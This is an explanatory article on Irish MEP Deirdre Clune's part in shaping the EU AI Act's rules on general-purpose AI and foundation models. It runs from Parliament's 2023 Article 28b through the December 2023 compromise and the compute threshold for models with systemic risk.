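# Deirdre Clune on general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act

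## Clune's role and the gap that ChatGPT exposed in the draft law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI), in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Commission had drafted it with AI systems for specific tasks in mind, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose AI, the kind of model that runs ChatGPT, during the talks. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, count these rules among the most controversial points of the negotiations.

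Deirdre Clune took part in those talks. She is a Fine Gael politician from Cork who represented Ireland South in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019 and from February 2020 to July 2024. She was a member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and its shadow rapporteur for the AI Act in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection.

### Who negotiated for Parliament

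When a bill reaches Parliament, a committee takes charge of it and names one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's amendments, seeks a majority for them and later leads the talks with the Council. Each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur, who negotiates the wording with the rapporteur and advises the group on how to vote. A shadow is not in charge of the drafting, but the EPP was the largest group in that Parliament, so a rapporteur from another group had good reason to want its votes.

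Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the AI Act jointly. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, was rapporteur for the internal market committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, was rapporteur for civil liberties. Their EPP counterparts were Clune on the internal market committee and Axel Voss, a German member, on civil liberties. Voss also wrote the opinion of a third committee, Legal Affairs, and spoke in that capacity when the full Parliament debated the bill in June 2023 (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023).

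Clune led on the Act for one political group in one committee. Some press material calls her a "lead lawmaker", but that description fits Benifei and Tudorache.

After the committees and the full Parliament have agreed on a position, Parliament's negotiators take it into trilogues, which are closed meetings with the Commission and the country that holds the Council presidency. The rapporteurs speak for Parliament, and the shadow rapporteurs sit on its team. Any agreement goes back to Parliament and the Council for a final vote. Most of what a shadow rapporteur argues for in these meetings is not made public, so the evidence for Clune's views consists largely of speeches and press statements.

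### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission's proposal sorted uses of AI into four classes based on risk, as Gstrein and colleagues describe. The law bans a few uses, such as social scoring, because they pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk uses are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. Limited-risk uses have transparency requirements, and the rest have no specific obligations.

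A system's risk class depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission's list of high-risk uses covered recruitment and expressly named the screening of applications, so a company selling software that ranks CVs would know that its product was high-risk. Before selling it, the company would have to assess the risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure that a human recruiter could oversee the result.

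The developer of a large language model sells access to it, and customers use it to write advertisements, summarise contracts, answer complaints or rank CVs. Because the developer has specified no single purpose, the model can't be matched to a purpose on the list. It therefore falls into no class, and its developer has no obligations under the high-risk rules. If a small recruitment firm then builds a CV-ranking product on the model, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for the quality of training data that it has never seen and that the developer has no duty to show it. Gstrein and colleagues note that such AI is by definition not limited to a specific purpose, and that a system's risk category depends on its purpose.

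The draft law's transparency rules required providers of public chatbots to design them so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. This duty applied to the chatbot itself and did not cover the training or testing of the underlying model.

"We are not regulating the technology but its use in certain contexts", Commission Vice-President Margaritis Schinas told Parliament on 19 May 2021, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021). A year later Margrethe Vestager, the Executive Vice-President in charge of digital policy, said the same principle would make the law future-proof, in a debate printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024). The idea is that techniques change every few years while hiring, lending and policing stay recognisable, so a list of uses should go out of date more slowly than a list of techniques. But this depends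 on somebody stating a use before the system goes on sale, and nobody has to do that for a language model.

Gstrein and colleagues describe how older machine learning required a new set of labelled data and a new model for every task. One model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. The developer of a *foundation model* instead trains it once on a very large and broad body of data, and others can then adapt it to many tasks. Parliament used that term in its 2023 text, but the final Act uses *general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* for a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that other firms can build into their own products. *Generative AI*, which produces text, images, audio or video, overlaps with both but is not a separate legal category in the Act.

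The CV example also shows why negotiators began to talk about the *AI value chain*, the line of firms between a model's developer and its end user. The recruitment firm is a *downstream provider*, a company that builds its own system on someone else's model. Much of the later argument was about how to divide duties between downstream providers and the developers of the models they use.

### The Council's position and the release of ChatGPT

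The governments had noticed the problem before the public did, and their diplomats had been drafting clauses on general-purpose AI since late 2021. On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted its negotiating position, which included separate articles on these systems. Under those articles, the high-risk requirements would also apply to a general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose or as a component of a high-risk product. Its developer would have to give downstream providers the information they needed to comply.

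The requirements came with two large qualifications. First, they would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation. It would have up to eighteen months after the law entered into force to do this. Second, a developer could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The Council therefore continued to regulate systems by their uses, extending this to possible uses, but left open what a developer would have to do.

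OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council's vote. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues cite this figure in saying that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. With so many people using ChatGPT, and other firms starting to build on the same kind of model, it became hard to defend a draft that gave the model's developer almost no duties or postponed the question for years. Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so its negotiators could still write new provisions.

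Both rapporteurs later acknowledged the gap. In the June 2023 debate, Benifei presented Parliament's chapter on systems like ChatGPT, centred on Article 28b on foundation models, as covering something the text had left out. In the same debate, Tudorache said, "What took me by surprise and by storm is generative AI". He had chaired Parliament's special committee on AI, which spent eighteen months on the subject, and was probably among the best-informed members in the house. His surprise is useful context for what Clune said in the same years.

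### What Clune had said about AI before ChatGPT

Clune had worked on AI policy before the AI Act, as lead rapporteur for a report on the digital single market and the use of AI for consumers (2020/2216(INI)). This was an own-initiative report, a non-binding text in which Parliament tells the Commission what it would like to see. The internal market committee adopted it by 39 votes with 5 abstentions, according to European Interest's *MEPs call for common set of rules on AI and more support*. The vote took place on 14 April 2021, a week before the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act.

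In that release, *Make Europe frontrunner in Artificial Intelligence rules* (EPP Group, 2021), Clune called AI "positive and transformative", citing the treatment of disease and the environmental impact of farming as examples. She added that AI needed trust to succeed in Europe, and that Europe needed the right environment for investment and innovation. EBX News also reported this in *Rules for artificial intelligence must be human centric, risk based and balanced* (2021).

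Parliament passed the resolution on 20 May 2021 by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions. The 93-paragraph text, the European Parliament's *Digital future of Europe* (2021), does not mention general-purpose AI, foundation models or language models. Most of its content on regulation concerns how AI is used. Parliament attributed the risks of AI to "the specific context and use-cases", asked for the strictest rules on the riskiest applications, and wanted AI in high-risk settings limited to specific purposes. It also asked for a broad definition of AI, so that the rules could adapt to later developments, and warned that needlessly complex requirements would burden small and medium-sized firms most.

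The resolution comes closest to addressing the value chain in its call for standards that cover components as well as full applications, and in its remark that sharing and reusing components helps AI to spread. Nobody had yet asked what the supplier of a component owes to the firm that builds on it. The question proved important for small firms, whom Clune's report was most meant to protect, because under the Commission's draft a small downstream provider could carry the whole burden.

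Clune presented the report in plenary on 19 May 2021. She listed as risks a lack of transparency or traceability, a lack of human oversight, and bias in decisions. She asked for regulation in proportion to risk, with the possibility of outright bans, and for one set of European rules in place of 27 national ones. She also stressed consumers' right to know when they are dealing with AI and how they can contest the outcome. Agence Europe, in *European Parliament in favour of resolution to improve use of AI*, quoted her on the same point after the vote. She did not mention general-purpose models in the speech, but her demand on consumers' rights does apply to a chatbot like ChatGPT, and it resembles the transparency duty already in the Commission's draft.

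Clune told members that she wanted "a forward-looking approach that is not application-specific", according to the European Parliament record. She was probably arguing against a rigid list of applications, although in hindsight her words could be read as an early argument for regulating models themselves. The sentence closely follows paragraph 55 of her own report, down to the warning about a "binary" approach that would soon be obsolete. In that paragraph, Parliament asked for a method that focuses on "the context, application and specific use of AI". Clune probably shortened the point so much that she said nearly the opposite of what the report says.

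Clune next spoke on the subject on 3 May 2022, in a debate on a report by Voss about AI in the digital age. She again did not mention foundation models. The omission is a little more significant than in 2021, when researchers at Stanford had not yet coined the term, because by now the AI Act had been proposed and the Council was already drafting its articles on general-purpose AI. Her examples were climate targets, farming and health care, and the requirements she named were human oversight, transparency and strong regulators. "We don't want to stop AI", she said, according to the text in the Official Journal.

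Clune also drew a contrast in that speech. The EU's recent laws on online platforms regulated practices that already existed, whereas with AI legislators had a chance to shape the technology in advance. The law should be future-proof, "with the ability to react so that we're not always coming from behind". ChatGPT appeared less than seven months later, and the Commission's draft was behind. It would be unfair to hold this against Clune in particular, given that Vestager made the same promise in the same debate and that Tudorache admitted to being surprised. Still, it means that her public statements up to that point give no position on general-purpose models, for or against. They show someone who wanted regulation by risk, worried about small firms and investment, and thought mostly about consumers facing a finished product. (EPP members also tabled amendments to the bill in 2022, which belong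 to the history of Article 28b.)

Parltrack's *54 Plenary speeches of Deirdre CLUNE*, a dated list compiled from Parliament's records, lists no speech by her in a debate on AI for the next thirteen months, until 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament voted on its position on the Act.

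## Parliament's 2023 duties for foundation models, and Clune's case for them

In April 2023 Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act announced in an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), that they would write separate rules for foundation models. Clune, Voss, both rapporteurs and eight other members signed the letter, which came out on 17 April, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. The signatories described the AI Act as a law for specific high-risk uses and argued that it now needed "a complementary set of preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, had recently called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. The signatories shared some of its concerns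 but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements".

Those rules became Article 28b. Euronews (2023) reported that the two committees approved their text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, after members had tabled more than 3,000 amendments. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the file, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Agence Europe reported that the first trilogue began that evening.

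Members were voting on the whole bill, so these majorities are weak evidence of their views on foundation models. The EPP's open dispute with the other groups was over live biometric identification in public places, such as facial recognition by police cameras. It opposed a ban and lost a separate committee vote on the ban by 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*.

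### The duties in Article 28b

Article 28b was Parliament's opening position for the trilogues and never became law in that form. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, called the duties on foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the Commission and Council drafts. The Council had wanted to wait for an implementing act. Under Parliament's text the developer would have to comply before releasing the model, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

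The official text, which the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal the following January, contains seven general duties. A provider of a foundation model would have to:

- show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
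- train the model only on datasets under appropriate "data governance", which included checking whether the sources were suitable and looking for bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and assess them with extensive testing and independent experts;
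- follow standards for cutting energy use, resource use and waste, once such standards existed, and design the model so that its consumption could be measured and logged;
- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that downstream providers could meet their own duties, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years;
- set up a quality management system, meaning internal procedures that ensure and document compliance, with some freedom to experiment in how it did this;
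- register the model in an EU database.

The first three duties affect how a company builds a model the most, and the final Act reserved its risk-mitigation duties for the most capable models. They are also the vaguest. The developer of a language model can't list every use that customers will find for it, so a regulator would have to decide which risks were "reasonably foreseeable". Discrimination in ranking CVs probably would be, since the Commission's list of high-risk uses included recruitment. "Appropriate" performance is harder to define. Parliament expected technical standards to supply the detail, and a developer that followed the published European standards would be presumed to have complied.

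In one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, Parliament also acknowledged a lack of expertise in conformity assessment for foundation models and described outside auditing methods as still under development. It therefore relied on developers' own evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Independent evaluators could take part, but the article did not require an outside body to approve a model before release.

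The fines could still be considerable. Agence Europe put them at up to €10 million or 2% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover.

Providers of models used for generative AI, and firms that specialised an existing model into a generative system, would have three further duties. They would have to comply with the disclosure rule in Article 52(1), build in adequate safeguards against generating content that broke EU law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. The safeguards would have to respect freedom of expression. Authors and publishers could learn something from the summary about what a developer had used, but whether that use was legal would still depend on existing copyright law.

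The disclosure duty was less clear than it sounds. Article 52(1), the Commission's transparency rule for chatbots, helps somebody talking to a chatbot but does little for somebody who later reads the chatbot's text on a website. Parliament's recital went further and called for generative models' content to be disclosed as AI-generated. Benifei told members on 13 June that Article 52 already provided for such marking in effect, but he expected the trilogues to spell it out more clearly. His speech is in the Irish-language edition of the record, the European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023).

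Parliament did not put foundation models in the high-risk class as such. The recital states that the new obligations "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". In the June debate, Svenja Hahn, the shadow rapporteur for the liberal Renew group, said in German that the negotiators had opted for quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI, and against bans or a high-risk classification.

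The difference was smaller than her phrase suggests. Much of Article 28b resembled the duties on risk, data and documentation that providers of high-risk systems faced. But developers of foundation models avoided the formal assessment procedure for high-risk systems, along with requirements that make sense only for a known use, such as human oversight of a particular decision.

### Sharing duties along the value chain

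In her statements, Clune emphasised the firms that build on foundation models more than the models' internal workings. The neighbouring provisions, Articles 28 and 28a, show what this would have meant for a small recruitment firm building a CV-ranking product on another company's model.

The firm would still be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to meet the high-risk requirements. But if it integrated a foundation model directly into that system, the model's developer would now have to give it technical documentation, relevant information about the model's capabilities, and any technical access or other assistance it needed to comply. *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggested that such integration would make the model itself high-risk. The wording of Article 28 supports only a duty for the developer to assist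 the firm.

Most small firms rent access to a model through an online interface and never hold a copy of it. In such cases, Parliament's recitals called for the developer to cooperate with the firm for as long as the service lasted, unless the developer had given the firm enough information, or restricted the service enough, for the firm to comply without further help.

Parliament also anticipated that a large developer could undo all this in its standard contract. Article 28a would release small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and start-ups from unfair terms that a supplier had imposed on them for components of high-risk systems. A clause giving the supplier the sole right to decide whether its documentation was good enough would count as unfair. The protection would apply only if the smaller firm had tried to negotiate the term, but the supplier would have to prove that it had not imposed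 the term. Trade secrets would remain protected, which would leave some room for dispute about how much a developer had to reveal.

Parliament reasoned that the downstream firm has little control over how the developer builds the model and little bargaining power to find out. It wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", with proportionate requirements for each party. This fits the concern for small firms in Clune's 2021 report and deals with what a component supplier owes its customer, which that report had left open.

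### What Clune said in May, June and July

Clune's first statement came on the day of the committee vote, in the EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023). She said the group had wanted "from the start" to address the "challenges and potential risks" of foundation models by "providing clear rules" and creating a framework for sharing necessary information along the value chain. She was "extremely pleased" that the committees' text had taken up what she called "our proposal" on these models. She also said the Act could become the de facto global standard for regulating AI while supporting innovation and economic growth.

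On 13 June Clune spoke for the EPP in the plenary debate. "The absolute minimum that we need to offer here is transparency", she said of foundation models, explaining that it must be clear when content was not made by a human. She said Parliament would "go one step further" and ask developers to share information with providers about how they had trained and developed their models. She also mentioned environmental sustainability and said the rules would build trust and provide oversight.

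Her "absolute minimum" matches the disclosure duty, in the broader sense of Parliament's recital, and her further step matches the documentation for downstream providers. She left out the duties on data governance, cybersecurity and illegal content, as well as the copyright summary, which Tudorache had singled out earlier in the debate. She described fairness and safety requirements only for high-risk systems. A listener who knew Article 28b only from this speech would have taken it for a transparency law with some oversight. A short speech has to leave things out, and she had supported "clear rules" on risks a month earlier, but it is reasonable to think she chose the parts she found easiest to defend or cared about most.

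The third speech, on 13 July, was broader and came in a debate Renew had secured on "Global Convergence on Generative AI". A day earlier, Renew Europe's *International cooperation is key for the development of Generative AI* (2023) had backed a code of conduct as a starting point for cooperation. This time Voss spoke for the EPP, and Clune spoke later as an individual member. The European Parliament's *Pełne sprawozdanie z obrad 13 lipca 2023 r* (2024) gives the full text of her speech. It appears in the Polish edition of the Official Journal, which prints speeches in their original languages.

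Clune began with how fast ChatGPT had spread, then turned to its possible effects on elections, education and jobs. She said generative AI would affect people "whether they choose to use it or not" and that this required a global approach. Governments could start agreeing on common principles before the AI Act took effect, she argued, with Parliament's text as "a blueprint". She summarised that text as "transparency, risks, audits and other technical details" for developers, so here she went beyond disclosure. "Audits" loosely described an article that asked for evaluation with independent experts but did not create a general system of outside audits.

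She also argued that different rules among like-minded partners could hold back innovation, so she welcomed work on common standards in the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for talks between the EU and the United States. She did not insist on a particular form ("guardrails, code of conduct, framework, whatever"). Other negotiators were more suspicious of voluntary arrangements. Benifei warned in the same debate that they must not undermine the legislation, and Kim van Sparrentak, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, asked the Commission to promise that it would not use them as a reason to leave foundation models unregulated. Clune did not raise that danger, but she wanted to use Parliament's position as the model for an international agreement, which suggests that she saw a code as an addition to binding rules.

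### Voss's warnings

The title of the EPP's May release, with its appeal not to fear AI, reflects Voss's remarks more than Clune's. Voss complained that some people had "a fear-driven approach to AI" that stifled its opportunities, and he wanted to prevent "unnecessary administrative burdens for SMEs and start-ups". Clune is not quoted making either point in the release.

The two kept to these different emphases in the June debate. Voss, speaking for the Legal Affairs Committee, said the bill was still too unbalanced and again called many of the proposals fear-driven. He asked for timely technical standards, more exemptions for small firms and possibly support for them within AI value chains. On 13 July, speaking for the group, he said that Europe would not secure its digital future mainly through fear-driven regulation. He did not cite Article 28b on any of these occasions, and he had signed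 the April letter that promised rules for foundation models. His remarks are therefore not evidence that he opposed the article, nor are they evidence of Clune's views.

### Whether the EPP wanted the rules "from the start"

Clune's claim about the EPP's early interest is hard to confirm. Her speeches in 2021 and 2022 did not mention general-purpose models. The group was working on the bill before ChatGPT appeared. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 amendments under Voss's name, the first dated 13 June 2022. One of them, a recital encouraging companies to use technology to reach carbon neutrality, reappears in very similar words in Parliament's 2023 position. That shows early influence on the bill, but the recital does not concern foundation models.

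Clune also took part in the drafting. Committee minutes from the European Parliament (2022) list her among the members who spoke on compromise amendments on 26 October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The minutes do not show what she wanted for general-purpose AI.

The April 2023 letter is evidence against reading "from the start" literally. Clune and Voss signed a statement that the recent spread of powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and they would have had less to reflect on if they had been pressing for such rules since 2021. Clune's July speech also suggests a later start. She told members that ChatGPT had been "in its infancy" when the Commission proposed the Act (in April 2021, before OpenAI had released it) and had entered the public consciousness only in the past few months. She most likely meant that the EPP had supported separate rules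 since Parliament began to discuss ChatGPT in earnest, which is plausible but a smaller claim than the one in the press release.

The phrase "our proposal" is also difficult to check, because the release does not identify a particular text. Tudorache told the plenary that he and his colleagues had found "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on the rules for generative AI and foundation models. He was a rapporteur speaking on the eve of a vote and had an interest in making the agreement look solid. But other negotiators also described the result as partly their own. Hahn said "we" had decided on quality standards, and Van Sparrentak took pride in the limits on large models and in mandatory environmental standards for systems like ChatGPT. Agence Europe reported that only The Left had not supported the committee text as a whole, while two groups further to the right were divided.

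The EPP may well have supplied wording on the value chain that the others accepted, since Clune described this part most specifically. It would be much harder to defend a claim that the EPP was responsible for all of Article 28b, because the article also included environmental duties that the Greens were celebrating and reflected a choice of regulatory method that Hahn credited to the negotiators together.

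### Industry objections and Clune's answers

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby group, worried that Parliament's version would slow the progress of AI. It wanted "promoting innovation" to be "at the core of the new regulation", according to *Europe's Push to Regulate AI Accelerates*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA. Clune agreed with the aim. In June she pointed to the bill's "ambitious regime to support innovation", especially regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test AI systems under supervision before selling them. She also argued that the law would build public trust and certainty. Neither point fully answers the objection, because a sandbox doesn't remove the duties a developer must meet before releasing a foundation model.

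Luke Scanlon, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, raised the more basic objection that the EU was treating a model like a product that must pass a fixed set of checks, although developers anywhere could obtain more than 150,000 open-source models. He thought it more realistic to manage risk and regulate the outcomes of use. This is close to the Commission's original principle, and to the 2021 report in which Clune had asked for a focus on context and specific use.

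The answer to the disagreement depends on whether the firm using a model can deal with the model's faults. Scanlon's approach works well when the firm can, for instance by testing a CV-ranking product and having a person review the rankings. It works less well when the fault is in training data that only the developer has seen. Clune's case for sharing information is a good but partial reply, since a recruitment firm can't assess a risk it can't discover. But a firm that learns of a bias may still be unable to remove it from a rented model. Parliament needed the duties on risk and data to address that problem, and these were the duties Clune said least about.

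She also said little about the cost to smaller developers. Article 28b had no exemption for them, so a European start-up releasing an open-source foundation model would have faced the same duties as OpenAI.

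## The December 2023 compromise, and her claim that regulation need not hinder innovation

In the trilogues, negotiators dropped Parliament's plan to put the same duties on every foundation model. By October 2023 they were discussing tiers, with light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. For the meeting of 24 October, Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed three tiers. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would meet some transparency requirements and "very capable" ones would have further duties. The third tier was for general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users.

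A tiered approach would spare a small European start-up most of the obligations in Article 28b. The stricter duties would mainly affect the leading providers, most of them non-European, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Parliament gave up its uniform rules. An agreement looked close after the October meeting, although a later note by the Council of the European Union records that the two sides settled nothing on foundation models that day.

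### The dispute of November 2023

Spain presented a draft on 5 November. Five days later France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, and the talks stalled (Bareis, 2023). The law firm Taylor Wessing, in its commentary *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributes the three governments' change of course to pressure from their own AI companies. The best known of these were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

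On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that the code would at first carry no sanctions. The governments argued that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", as quoted in ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. They were now using the Commission's own 2021 principle against Parliament's text.

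France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so with one more government they could have blocked the law in the Council. Table.Media's *MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) reported no Council majority for statutory rules and no support in Parliament for dropping them. A meeting of the shadow rapporteurs, who included Clune, fell through on Monday 20 November. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council met a week later but made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*.

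Spain proposed another draft on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It kept binding duties but let providers show compliance by following a code of practice. It put a model in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

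Industry groups lobbied hard in the same weeks. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE and its national members backed the governments that wanted only transparency standards. They wrote in *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured". Four days later, six technology associations objected in a joint statement, DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023), that the criteria for the tiers had no clear link to risk.

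Both statements nevertheless included requests for information to be shared along the AI value chain, and DOT Europe wanted the Act to set up a formal mechanism for this. Smaller firms were also less hostile to the rules than these statements suggest. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, pointed out that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance supported requirements for these models.

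### The agreement of 8 December

The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. In *The European AI Act is here!*, Breton (2023), the responsible commissioner, said the session had lasted 37 hours. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the negotiators took much of the substance from Parliament and the structure from the Council. The rules on general-purpose AI models are now in Articles 51 to 55 of the Act.

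The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text, lists four duties for every provider of a GPAI model:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' refusals to let others mine their works for data;
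- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The small recruitment firm with the CV-ranking product would therefore learn what kinds of data the developer had used, where they came from and how the developer had selected them, within the limits of trade secrecy. Article 54 also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the two on copyright and training content. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights (the numbers set during training), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can find by examining the model. But weights reveal little about the training data, so a firm building on an open model may have to rely on the public summary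 of that data.

### The compute threshold

The upper tier is for GPAI models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread through the value chain. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

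For a typical language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments that the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the Commission's guidelines that matches this rule, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

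Two larger models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens, fall on opposite sides of the line:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold;
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25, above it.

With that amount of data, a model crosses the compute threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Spain's November figure of 10^26 would have left even the 405-billion-parameter model below the threshold, so the final deal was stricter on this point than the draft from ten days earlier.

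A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The provider may argue that the model lacks such capabilities despite meeting the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the model stays in the upper tier if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier when it falls below the threshold. Spain's test of 10,000 business users remains only as one of the criteria for such decisions.

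Providers in the upper tier have four more duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models); and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Spain's draft had required an evaluation of every GPAI model.

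| Subject | Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks | All foundation models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Testing | Extensive testing of all models, with independent experts | All providers document their tests; mandatory evaluation only for systemic risk |
| Training data | Check sources and look for bias | Document the data and publish a summary |
| Copyright | Summary of protected training data | Summary of all training content, plus a compliance policy |
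| Information for downstream providers | All models | All models except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Energy | Follow efficiency standards, measure consumption | Document consumption |
| Registration | Every model, in an EU database | Commission list of models with systemic risk |
| Open source | No exemption | Partial exemption |

Most of the rules became narrower, and copyright is the main exception. The duty to inform downstream providers, which Clune had emphasised in June, stayed almost unchanged. The marking of AI-generated content, her "absolute minimum", moved to the Act's general transparency rules in Article 50. The duties on risk and data, which she had left out of that speech, were narrowed or now apply only to the upper tier. This doesn't show that she caused the result, because the information duty was the only part that almost nobody opposed.

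### Clune's statement and Voss's

The EPP Group published its reaction, *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks*, at 23:41 on 8 December 2023. In it, Clune said that regulating foundation models in particular was "not inherently anti-innovation". She said it could lead to a "more trustworthy and reliable AI ecosystem" that encouraged responsible development and attracted investment. She expected "clear guidelines and oversight mechanisms" to create good conditions for developing AI.

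Although the deal covered the whole Act, she chose foundation models for this defence. She was probably answering the charge, common that autumn, that rules for these models would hold European developers back. She made no known public statement on the tiers, the compute threshold or the French, German and Italian paper, and her pleasure at the deal as a whole does not show what she thought of any of them.

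Voss had a different emphasis in the same release: "We argued against over-regulation and pushed for much more flexibility". He wanted Europe to remain competitive, and said the Act would work only with legal certainty, harmonised standards, clear guidelines and enforcement. Clune said the EU was establishing clear guidelines, while Voss treated them as work still to do. The two statements are compatible, but the weakest part of Clune's argument is its reliance on guidelines that Voss treated as unfinished.

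That argument contains a modest claim and a more ambitious one. "Not inherently" means only that rules for foundation models don't have to slow innovation, and a single well-designed rule would be enough to prove it. The ambitious claim is that such rules can help, and it has three steps:

1. Clear rules and oversight make AI more trustworthy, so people have better reason to trust it.
2. Trust attracts investment and makes people readier to use AI.
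3. Regulating foundation models can therefore help innovation.

Clune (2024) made the point about use later, in a paid article in the *Irish Times*, where she wrote that the Act would bring certainty, "which helps the uptake of AI within society". The argument also requires the gain from trust to be larger than the cost of complying, which she did not state.

### Whether the rules are clear

DIGITALEUROPE's complaint that nobody can measure "high impact" became much weaker once the law set a numerical compute threshold, because a developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. The harder objection is that compute is the wrong thing to measure. Google argued this in a position paper of October 2023, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It gave the example of two models trained with equal compute, one with carefully checked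 data and continuous safety testing and the other with neither, which would fall in the same tier. Better training methods also let small models do what once took large ones, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. Google preferred to judge models by their performance in tests, much as regulators crash-test cars.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute as an easy way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. On that view, Google's careful developer has little reason to object, since it would mostly have to document tests it already runs. This defence is weaker for small but dangerous models, which escape scrutiny unless the Commission notices and designates them.

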